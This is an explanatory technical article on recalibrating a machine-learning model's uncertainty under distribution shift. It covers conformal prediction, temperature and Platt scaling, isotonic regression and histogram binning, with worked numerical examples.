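# Recalibrating a Model's Uncertainty with a Small Labelled Sample from the Target Population

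## Why a biased training sample makes a model overconfident

A machine-learning model learns from labelled cases, which are inputs, such as X-rays or loan applications, paired with the right answer. It then predicts the answer for new inputs. Many models also attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction, such as an 80% probability of pneumonia or a price range for a house. Recalibration corrects that measure after training, usually without changing the predictions.

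Recalibration is most needed when a model is used on cases unlike its training data. The source is the population from which the training data, and usually most of the labels, come. The target is the population on which people use the model, and for which its uncertainty has to be right. If the source consists mostly of easy cases and the target has many hard ones, the model's error margins will tend to be too narrow for the target and its probabilities too extreme. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that most methods for correcting a model's uncertainty ignored possible differences between source and target, and so could overestimate certainty.

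### Probabilities and prediction sets

A probabilistic classifier outputs a probability for each possible answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers turn out to be correct. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability of pneumonia to each of 200 patients based on their X-rays. The model is calibrated at that level if 160 of them have pneumonia, and overconfident if only 130 (65%) do.

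Park and colleagues write the calibration condition as P(y = k | f(x)ₖ = t) = t for every class k and every probability t, where f(x)ₖ is the probability the model assigns to class k on input x. The probability P is taken over a particular population, so calibration depends on the population as well as the model. A model that is calibrated for one hospital's patients may not be calibrated for another's.

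Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and average the gaps. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cautions that the choice of groups can influence the result, especially in small test sets. A model can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

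The other common form of stated uncertainty is a prediction set, which is the set of labels or interval of values that a method gives as plausible for one case. The method's coverage is the share of target cases whose set contains the true answer. If a program lists possible diagnoses for 1,000 patients and 900 of the lists include the right one, coverage is 90%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the usual aim as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the set for input X and α is an error rate the user picks, say 0.1. Large sets signal high uncertainty. A set of every possible label always contains the true one, so a good method has to reach the desired coverage with small sets.

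Whether prediction sets or calibrated probabilities are more useful depends on the task. With only two classes, a prediction set that contains both is uninformative, and Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful in that case. Calibration guarantees weaken as the number of classes grows, which makes prediction sets more attractive.

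Ordinary coverage is averaged over the whole population, while conditional coverage is measured within a group of cases or at a given input. A method can reach 90% coverage on average while covering nearly everyone in a large group and only half of a small one.

### Who gets a label

In many fields the labelled cases are not a random sample. Ulichney and Coston (2026) observe in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that outcomes exist only for approved borrowers, hired applicants or patients who had the diagnostic test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. Astronomers have measured distances mainly for bright galaxies, and Dey and Speagle (2026) reproduce this bias in simulation in *Tabular Foundation Models Dramatically Outperform Bespoke Photometric Redshift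 Estimators*.

Sometimes a training sample is biased only because developers used the records they could get. The Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis in hospital patients, was trained on data from three healthcare systems before hospitals across the United States adopted it. Critics later found that it generalised poorly. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) cites this case as motivation.

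Liu and colleagues treat a biased source as a selected part of the target. Let S = 1 for the cases that enter the source and S = 0 for the rest. With x for the input and y for the answer, Bayes' rule then gives

p_source(x, y) = p_target(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1).

If every case has the same chance of selection, the last factor equals 1 and the source has the same distribution as the target. If the chance varies, the source differs from the target in one of three ways, depending on whether the chance varies with the input, the answer or both. A source that isn't part of its target, such as one from another country or from ten years ago, can differ in the same three ways.

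### Covariate shift, label shift and joint shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of the answer given the input does not. Selecting examples based only on x causes this kind of shift, because the selection probability cancels out of p(y | x). For example, a 75-year-old with a given set of symptoms has the same chance of pneumonia at a hospital in a town of young families as at one near a retirement community, but the second hospital sees more 75-year-olds. A model that output the exact probability for every input would stay calibrated after such a change. Real models are right only on average over groups of inputs, and that average changes with the mix of inputs.

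In label shift, class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a pandemic, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

*Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that tells beetles from butterflies. It is trained on insects from a forest, where beetles are common, and then used in a meadow. Suppose that 1,000 forest insects include 500 beetles and 500 butterflies, and that 90 of the beetles and 10 of the butterflies have small wings and a large body. The classifier learns to assign such an insect a 90% probability of being a beetle, which is correct in the forest. Now suppose that 1,000 meadow insects include 200 beetles and 800 butterflies, and that the same fraction of each kind has that build as in the forest. That gives 36 beetles and 16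 butterflies. Only 36 of these 52 insects, or 69%, are beetles, so the classifier's 90% is far too high.

Even a perfect source model fails in this way. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two classes that are equally common in the source, but one makes up 80% of the target. They used the exact source probabilities as the classifier. An input with a 50% probability of belonging to each class in the source has an 80% probability of belonging to the more common class in the target. In a second simulation, with three classes, they changed the class shares from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, and standard prediction sets contained the true class less often than intended.

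A joint shift is a change in inputs and answers that neither of these restrictions describes. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, the rate of leaving has risen in some American states and dropped in others. Both the overall frequency of leavers and the link between a customer's state and whether they leave have changed. Selection can also make p(y | x) appear to change, for example when doctors order tests for reasons that the model's inputs do not record. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes this problem for heart patients.

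### A worked example with easy and hard cases

We can calculate how overconfident a model becomes in a simple example. The model predicts a number, and its errors are normally distributed with mean zero. Their standard deviation is 1 in easy cases and 3 in hard ones, and the input shows whether a case is easy or hard. Easy cases make up 50% of the target population but 90% of the training sample, as would happen if they were nine times as likely as hard cases to be labelled.

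The developer wants a single margin h such that the interval from h below the prediction to h above it contains the true answer in 90% of cases. A normal error with standard deviation σ falls within that margin with probability 2Φ(h/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the source, the developer therefore solves

0.9 × [2Φ(h) − 1] + 0.1 × [2Φ(h/3) − 1] = 0.90,

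which gives a half-width h of about 1.93. This interval covers 94.7% of easy cases and 48.0% of hard ones, in either population. Only the weights differ:

| Population | Easy cases | Hard cases | Coverage of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.947 + 0.1 × 0.480 = 0.90 |
| Target | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.947 + 0.5 × 0.480 = 0.71 |

In the target, the interval misses the truth in 29% of cases, nearly three times the intended rate. The model performs as well on easy cases and on hard ones as it did in the source, but the target has a larger share of hard cases. The interval already missed in more than half of the hard cases in the source, but they were too rare there to lower average coverage much. This change in the mix is called covariate shift, and it does harm here because the interval has poor conditional coverage, meaning that its coverage is too low for hard cases.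 With a margin of 1.64 for easy cases and 4.93 for hard ones, coverage would be 90% whatever the mix.

A biased sample produces overconfidence when it over-represents the cases on which the model does well or, as with the beetles, the class that the model favours. If the source had instead held more hard cases than the target, the developer's interval would have been wider than necessary.

### Overfitting is a separate fault

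Overfitting, a more familiar problem, can also make a model overconfident. Ziegler and Czyż distinguish a classifier that has overfitted, by picking up peculiarities of its training data, from one whose training population is biased. An overfitted model has smaller errors on its training cases than on fresh cases from the same source, so a margin based on the training errors is too narrow even for those fresh cases.

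The worked example contains no overfitting, since the developer knew the source errors exactly. Suppose instead that overfitting makes errors on the training cases look 20% smaller than they are. The developer would then choose a half-width of about 1.55, which covers 83% of fresh source cases and 64% of the target. Using labelled source cases held back from training, the developer could detect this mistake and restore the half-width to 1.93. Coverage would return to 90% in the source but rise only to 71% in the target. More source data of the same kind would not close the remaining gap, which comes from the mix.

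Experiments with real models show a similar pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one constant, on Earth-observation models. The correction worked on images similar to the clean ones used to choose the constant. On images with heavy cloud, one type of model had an expected calibration error of 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it.

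Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as new scanners, places and patient groups. On several tasks, the corrections that did best on the changed data sometimes substantially worsened calibration on the original data. We would expect this from the worked example, where no single margin gives 90% coverage for both mixes.

A developer also cannot rely on a fall in accuracy as a warning of poor calibration. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research that found calibration deteriorates under shift even where accuracy partly holds up.

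### What data there are, and what they leave open

A developer who wants to correct the uncertainty may have up to three kinds of data:

- Source labels are usually the most plentiful. In the worked example they reveal that errors have a standard deviation of 1 in easy cases and 3 in hard ones.
- Unlabelled target inputs tend to be cheap, because any use of the model produces them. They reveal that half of the target is hard. Park and colleagues and Ulichney and Coston both work with source labels and unlabelled target inputs. Liu and colleagues make do with less, namely full target data on a few variables such as income and education, and only means and variances for the rest.
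- A small labelled sample from the target is the most expensive kind, since somebody has to test the patient or measure the galaxy. When the developer keeps it out of training and uses it only to correct the stated uncertainty, it is a calibration sample. It shows the model's errors in the target directly, though with the noise of a small sample.

A random sample from the target also has the advantage that its cases are exchangeable with future target cases, which means that reordering them all does not change their joint distribution. The basic coverage guarantee that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove relies on exchangeability. Source and target cases are not exchangeable when the two populations differ.

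The first two kinds of data are enough to work out the 71% only if we assume that hard cases in the target resemble hard cases in the source. If errors in the target's hard cases really have a standard deviation of 5, coverage is about 62%, but the unlabelled inputs look the same, half easy and half hard. Chen and colleagues make the general point that under an unrestricted joint shift, the target's inputs are compatible with any distribution of answers, so nobody can work out the model's performance on the target without target labels or a further assumption.

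Covariate shift and label shift are assumptions about how the source and target populations are related, and either one lets a developer reuse the source labels for the target. A developer with a labelled calibration sample from the target needs neither assumption, but has to pay for the labels and trust that the sample is representative. Approaches to recalibration therefore differ in how much they assume about the link between source and target.

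## Setting the error margin on fresh labels from the target

A developer with a random labelled sample from the target can measure the model's errors on it and set the error margin to match. The standard method is conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Statisticians including Jing Lei, Emmanuel Candès, Rina Foygel Barber and Ryan Tibshirani later developed it.

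Vovk (2012) and Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) hold that coverage does not depend on how the developer trained the model or how biased its training data were. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so the training cases can come from anywhere. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues' *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* lets the source "differ arbitrarily" from the target and assumes only that the model is fixed and outputs a probability for each label.

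The most common version is split conformal prediction. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) traces it to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. The name comes from splitting the labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration. Splitting usually leaves the model fewer cases to learn from, but if the model has already been trained on source labels, the whole target sample can be used for calibration.

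### The procedure

Split conformal prediction has five steps:

1. Fix the model. Nothing about it may change from here on.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that says how badly a possible answer y fits the model's prediction for input x. For numerical predictions the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the prediction.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n cases in the calibration sample.
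4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. For a new case, admit every answer whose score is no higher than q.

Suppose a model predicts house prices, and the developer looks up the sale prices of 19 randomly chosen houses in the target city. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The model's errors, sorted and in thousands of dollars, are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 22, 25, 29, 34, 40, 47 and 70. The 18th is 47, so the margin is $47,000. If the model predicts $300,000 for another house, the interval runs from $253,000 to $347,000.

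With fewer than nine labels and a 90% coverage target, k is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

For classification, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) starts with a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the true class. Suppose a diagnostic model gives a new patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 22% of bronchitis, 13% of heart failure and 5% of a blood clot in the lung. If the 18th smallest of 19 target scores is 0.85, the prediction set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%, which means pneumonia and bronchitis. The 18th smallest score might have been only 0.60 on source patients, because the model rarely gave their correct diagnosis a low probability. The cut-off would then have been 40%, and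 the set would have contained only pneumonia.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the new case with the calibration cases. Call the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case's true answer. Sₙ₊₁ is unknown, but the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Since the model is fixed, the same formula produces all n + 1 scores, so if the cases are exchangeable, their scores are too.

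Suppose first that no two scores tie. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).

If the new score's rank is k or less, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score, q, lies above it. If its rank is greater than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and q is one of them. The set therefore contains the true answer exactly when the rank is at most k, which gives

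P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1).

For the 19 houses this is 18/20, or exactly 90%. In general, rounding up adds less than 1 to (n + 1)(1 − α), so coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can push coverage above the upper limit but never below the lower one, because the set includes any answer whose score equals the threshold. The lower limit goes back to Vovk and colleagues, and *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) added the upper one.

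The proof also explains the "+1" in step 4, which matters when there are few labels. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) set thresholds meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations. Across 1,000 random splits, each with 25 calibration cases, the corrected threshold caught 92.2% on average and the uncorrected one caught 84.8%. These figures fit the formula, which gives 24/26 = 92.3% for the 24th smallest of 25 scores and 22/26 = 84.6% for the 22nd. With 200 calibration cases, the two thresholds caught 90.1% and 89.6%.

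The probability in the guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration sample and the new case. The model stays fixed, and Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) note in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that the guarantee holds conditional on the data used to fit the model. If many developers with the same model each drew 19 houses, set a threshold and then priced one more house, about 90% of their intervals would contain the sale price. A particular developer's intervals may contain the sale price for somewhat more or less than 90% of future houses, and coverage may be higher for some kinds of house than for others.

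Vovk (2025) proves in *Inductive randomness predictors* that for every split conformal method, there is another method with this guarantee whose sets are never larger and sometimes smaller. Vovk treats split conformal prediction as a test of each possible answer. The test computes the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the candidate's own, and rejects the candidate if that share is α or less. The share can't fall below 1/(n + 1), because the candidate's score counts towards it. Vovk constructs valid tests in which the corresponding value can be as low as about 0.37/n. It is not yet known whether any of these alternatives is clearly more useful.

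### Why the labels have to come from the target

The guarantee applies to the population that supplied the calibration sample. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that developers typically collect validation data together with the training data, then use the model in other clinics that acquire images differently. It recommends a new, representative calibration set for each setting.

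The loss of coverage can be modest or severe. Tibshirani and colleagues calibrated a linear regression on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 trials, average coverage was 90.2% on test cases from the same population and 82.2% after they changed the mix of inputs. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease. Four met the 90% target on patients from the dataset used for calibration, but coverage was below 25% for all five on a second group of patients.

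Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, compared source and target labels. They trained a model to distinguish two subtypes of pancreatic cancer on 140 tumours from one research programme, then applied it to 150 from another. Four conformal methods, calibrated on the first group and set to 95% coverage, covered between 78% and 85% of the second. When the researchers roughly tripled the size of the source calibration set, coverage rose to 93% at the 95% setting, but was only 82% at the 90% setting.

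Finally, they left the classifier unchanged and calibrated it on a held-out part of the second group, which included 37 tumours of the rarer subtype. Average coverage over 20 random splits was 98% for the 95% target and 97% for the 90% target. This is good evidence that the change of population caused the shortfall, rather than a lack of calibration data, although it concerns only one pair of datasets.

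### The easy and hard cases again

In the earlier example, the half-width of 1.93 set on source data gave only 71% coverage in the target, where half the cases are hard. With a large random sample from the target, the threshold settles close to the h that solves

0.5 × [2Φ(h) − 1] + 0.5 × [2Φ(h/3) − 1] = 0.90,

which is about 3.85. The interval becomes twice as wide, and average coverage returns to 90%.

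The developer does not need to know that hard cases have become more common, or even that there are two kinds of case. If errors in the target's hard cases had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 3, the same procedure would give a half-width of about 6.41, and coverage would again be 90%. The procedure would also correct for overfitting, so the developer who had set a half-width of 1.55 because of overfitting would also get 3.85.

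The model makes the same errors as before, but the interval is now wide enough to allow for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the upper limit on coverage does not limit the size of the sets, since a poorly fitting model needs wide intervals.

Lei and colleagues showed this in simulations. They fitted linear regressions in three settings of increasing difficulty and calibrated each for 90% coverage. Actual coverage was 90.5%, 89.8% and 89.6%, while the average interval length rose from 3.8 to 7.4 to 24.9. With several other kinds of model, coverage also stayed close to 90% however badly the model predicted, and interval length closely followed the model's errors on test data.

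To reach 95% coverage with labels from the target population, the method in the cancer study had to refer about 61% of tumours for further review, because their prediction sets did not contain exactly one subtype. With an 80% coverage target, it referred only 7%, and actual coverage was 89%. A doctor might find the 80% version more useful, even though its guarantee is weaker.

### Choosing a better score

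An interval of 3.85 either side is wasteful for easy cases, where 1.64 would be enough. The absolute error always produces intervals of the same width. If the model also states a spread σ(x), meaning its own estimate of the typical size of its error at input x, the developer can use the scaled score

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x),

and the interval becomes f(x) ± q × σ(x). The calibration sample sets the overall scale q, and the model decides which cases get wide intervals.

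In the example, a model that correctly states spreads of 1 and 3 gets a threshold of about 1.64. If it is overconfident and states half the true spreads, 0.5 and 1.5, the threshold doubles and the intervals come out the same. Only the ratio between the spreads matters. If the model has them the wrong way round, coverage is still 90%, but the intervals are much worse than with no spread at all:

| Score | Half-width, easy cases | Half-width, hard cases | Average half-width in the target |
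|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Scaled by the true spreads, 1 and 3 | 1.64 | 4.93 | 3.29 |
| Scaled by half the true spreads, 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.64 | 4.93 | 3.29 |
| Scaled by reversed spreads, 3 and 1 | 11.5 | 3.85 | 7.7 |

Lei and colleagues tested the scaled score on simulated data whose noise increased with the input. They estimated the spread from the training half of the data. Scaling reduced the average interval length from 1.247 to 1.105, and coverage was close to 90% with and without it. They caution that scaling will generally lengthen the intervals if the noise is the same everywhere, because estimating the spread adds its own noise.

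Some models predict a range directly, by estimating a low and a high quantile of the answer. For these models, the score can be the distance from the true answer to the nearer end of the range, counted as negative if the answer lies inside. Calibration then moves both ends outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative. If a model's range for a house is $200,000 to $260,000 and q is $15,000, the corrected interval is $185,000 to $275,000. Angelopoulos and Bates consider this often the best choice for numerical answers, because such ranges tend to have good coverage even before calibration. That advantage may shrink if the model learned its quantiles from a biased source.

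For classification, they describe a score that adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. For the patient above, pneumonia scores 0.60, bronchitis 0.82, heart failure 0.95 and a blood clot 1.00, so a threshold of 0.96 would include the first three diagnoses in the set. A simpler score, based only on the true class's probability, gives the smallest sets on average, but those sets tend to contain the true class too rarely for hard groups and too often for easy ones.

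Even a useless score satisfies the guarantee. If the score were a random number, a 90% prediction set for a problem with ten classes would contain about nine of them, chosen at random. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. The developer must choose the score without using the calibration labels, because if it were fitted to them, their scores would no longer be comparable with the new case's, and the rank argument would fail. The developer can estimate the spread from source labels, and an error in that estimate affects the width of the intervals but not their average coverage. If the source labels poorly indicate where the model errs in the target, the developer can use some target labels to estimate the spread, which leaves fewer for calibration.

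## Correcting the stated probabilities

Some decisions require a probability rather than a prediction set. Suppose a doctor thinks that missing a case of pneumonia is four times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. The doctor should then treat every patient whose probability of pneumonia is above 20%.

A developer can correct an overconfident model's probabilities by fitting a function that takes the stated probability and returns a better calibrated one. The simplest corrections have only one or two parameters, so they need few labels. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual size of the calibration sample as between a few hundred and a few thousand cases.

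### Temperature scaling

A classifier usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature. With zₖ for the logit of class k, the corrected probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

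With two classes, the formula divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the temperature T. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 in cases where 0.7 would be correct. The log-odds of 0.9 are ln 9 = 2.197 and those of 0.7 are ln(7/3) = 0.847, so T should be 2.197/0.847, or about 2.59.

When a model outputs only probabilities, the developer can raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives the same result as dividing the logits by T.

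The developer normally chooses the T that minimises the log loss on the calibration sample. The log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is a single best temperature if the model misclassifies at least one case in the sample. At that temperature, the observed log loss equals the loss we would expect if the corrected probabilities were true. Overconfident probabilities imply a lower loss than the observed one, and raising T to the best temperature removes the difference.

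The method fails badly if the sample contains no errors, because the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and the fit pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. A small sample can easily contain no errors. A model that is right 95% of the time makes none in 36% of random samples of 20 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction cannot make the model more confident.

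Temperature scaling does not guarantee calibration in the way that conformal prediction guarantees coverage. As the sample grows, the fitted temperature approaches the one that brings the model's probabilities closest to the true ones, as measured by log loss, but even that temperature may leave the model poorly calibrated.

### Adding an intercept

Temperature scaling never changes a two-class probability of 50%, so it corrects label shift poorly. In the earlier insect example, a beetle probability of 50% in the forest should become 20% in the meadow, and 90% should become 69%. Both corrections subtract ln 4, or 1.39, from the log-odds.

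Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, allows for this by adding an intercept b to a slope a:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b.

Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) fits both a and b by minimising the log loss on held-out labels. Zollo and colleagues apply a similar formula to the stated probability instead of its log-odds.

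Medical statisticians call the method logistic recalibration, and have long used it to adapt a risk model to a new hospital. The intercept corrects the overall rate, for instance if fewer patients die than the model predicts, and the slope corrects the spread of the probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the slope in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. A slope between 0 and 1 meant that the probabilities "vary too much", which we now call overconfidence. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

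Platt scaling keeps cases in the same order if the slope is positive, but the intercept can move some probabilities across 50%, changing the predicted class. As the sample grows, Platt scaling, like temperature scaling, is guaranteed only to approach the best correction its formula allows.

Matrix scaling, a more general version for many classes, lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones. It has K² + K parameters for K classes, or 110 for ten, so it can easily overfit a small sample. According to Mattei and Loureiro, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that temperature scaling worked better, although later researchers made matrix scaling competitive by penalising large adjustments. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never changes the predicted class.

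### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Unlike the methods above, which fix the shape of the correction in advance, isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never lead to a lower corrected one. The developer sorts the calibration cases by stated probability and writes 1 beside each case where the event happened and 0 beside the others. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the developer replaces both with their average, and repeats this until the values never fall.

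Suppose eight cases, ordered from lowest to highest stated probability, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Isotonic regression merges the second and third cases into a block with a value of 0.5, and the next three into a block with a value of 0.67. The corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1 and 1. The last two cases now have a probability of 100% based on two labels, so with a small sample isotonic regression can itself create overconfidence at the extremes.

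Histogram binning groups the cases into bins by stated probability and replaces each stated probability with the event's frequency in its bin. If the event happened in 14 of the 20 calibration cases in the top bin, every future case in that bin gets a probability of 70%.

With 200 labels in ten equal bins, each observed frequency is based on 20 cases. If the true frequency is 0.7, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10, so the observed frequency could easily be 60% or 80%. A frequency based on all 200 cases would have a standard error of only about 0.03. A correction with one parameter has roughly this advantage because it uses all 200 labels to estimate that parameter, provided that the correction has the right shape.

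*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared the methods on the confidence scores of Laya, a model whose decisions take set forms, such as a choice from a list. It fitted separate corrections for different kinds of decision and measured the average calibration error on held-out cases. To cut the original error by more than 35%, temperature scaling needed 10 labels for each kind of decision, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80.

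Temperature scaling soon stopped improving, however. Its error was 0.089 with 10 labels for each kind of decision and 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels and reached 0.046 with 320. The exact numbers will differ for other models, but we expect corrections with fewer parameters to work with fewer labels and to stop improving sooner.

### How many bins to use

More bins allow a finer correction but leave fewer labels in each. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, work out the best compromise for two classes and bins with equal numbers of cases. Let p be the stated probability, Y the outcome (1 or 0) and h(p) the corrected probability. The ideal correction would return E[Y | p], the true frequency among target cases with that stated probability. The risk of a correction is its mean squared distance from this ideal, and it splits into two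 parts:

E[(h(p) − E[Y | p])²] = E[(h(p) − E[Y | h(p)])²] + E[(E[Y | h(p)] − E[Y | p])²].

The risk has two parts. The calibration risk measures how far the corrected probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and the sharpness risk measures how much information the correction loses by giving the same probability to cases that really differ. With a single bin, for example, every patient would get the overall rate of disease, so the probabilities would not distinguish patients at high risk from those at low risk.

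For n labels and B bins, Sun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total risk is at most of the order of

B/n + 1/B²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term comes from the noise in each bin's frequency, since a bin has n/B labels. The second comes from treating all the cases in a bin alike. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives 1/n = 2/B³, so the best number of bins grows as the cube root of n. A developer needs eight times as many labels to justify twice as many bins.

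With the best number of bins, the risk falls as n^(−2/3). Since the risk is a squared error, halving the typical error in a probability takes eight times as many labels. If a formula such as Platt's has exactly the right shape, the risk falls roughly as 1/n, and halving the error takes only four times as many labels. If the shape is wrong, some error remains however many labels there are, whereas the error from binning keeps shrinking as labels are added.

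The theorem assumes that the stated probabilities vary continuously and that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. To get a rate of 1/B² rather than 1/B, the frequency must also not change too abruptly where there are few cases. In simulations with 100 to 10 million labels, the calibration risk was proportional to B^0.93/n^0.97, close to the predicted B/n, and the sharpness risk was proportional to 1/B^1.75. The total risk changed little near its minimum, so the exact number of bins isn't critical.

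For small samples, the bound is too loose to guarantee a small error. With 200 labels, ten bins and 90% certainty, the formula for the calibration part gives a bound of about 0.45 on the typical error, although the standard error is about 0.10. With 10,000 labels and 20 bins, the bound is about 0.08.

The loss of sharpness can also be serious. In another of their simulations, only 10% of target cases were positive, and the developer used 100 target labels and about five bins. The calibration risk was 0.002, but the sharpness risk was 0.049, equivalent to a typical error of 0.22. The top bin held at least a fifth of all cases, so it must have mixed the positive cases with many that were clearly negative. Sun and colleagues avoid much of this loss under label shift by learning the bins from source labels.

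### Correcting a whole predicted distribution

Some models predict a number by giving a probability distribution, such as a bell curve for the price of a house. Let F(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to an answer of y or less. For each calibration case, the developer computes the probability integral transform, u = F(y | x), at the true answer y. If the distributions are right, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of true answers fall below the model's 5% point. If the errors are normal but the model states half their true spread, 21% of true answers fall below that point and 21% fall above the 95% point.

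The correction uses the observed values of u to relabel the model's percentage points. With 19 calibration cases, the smallest u gives the new 5% point and the largest gives the new 95% point. If the smallest u is 0.001, the new 5% point for any house is the price below which the model put only 0.1% of its probability.

The rank argument behind split conformal prediction also gives this method a finite-sample guarantee. On average, a new answer lies between the two corrected points with probability 18/20, or 90%.

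With very few labels, the developer can instead multiply every stated standard deviation σ by the same factor. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, extend recalibration to predictions of a mean and variance using the Dawid–Sebastiani score, (y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ², where y is the outcome and μ is the predicted mean. Multiplying every σ² by c gives the lowest average score when c equals the average of (y − μ)²/σ² in the calibration sample. If errors are typically twice as large as stated, c is 4 and the standard deviations double. With 50 labels and normal errors, each corrected standard deviation has a standard error of about 10%.

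### Errors that differ between groups

Applying one correction to all cases can make some probabilities less accurate. Suppose the model says 0.9 for half the target cases, where 0.7 is right, and correctly says 0.6 for the other half. A temperature of 2.59 corrects the first half but changes the correct 0.6 to 0.54. Minimising the log loss over both halves gives a temperature of about 2.44 and probabilities of 0.71 and 0.54. The fit is closer for the first half because changing the temperature moves extreme probabilities more.

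In this example, Platt scaling can correct both halves with a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of 0.31. But the same line also changes a stated 0.1 to 0.44, and a sample with no such cases provides no evidence for that change.

Suppose a model says 0.9 for two groups but is right 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A correction that uses only the stated probability can't be accurate for both groups, because it gives them the same number. If the groups are equally large, the best choice is 0.8, which is wrong for each. Zollo and colleagues warn that a correction can make calibration worse for some kinds of input, especially if it has only one parameter. They propose letting the system decline to predict a chosen share of cases, so that the correction has to fit only the rest.

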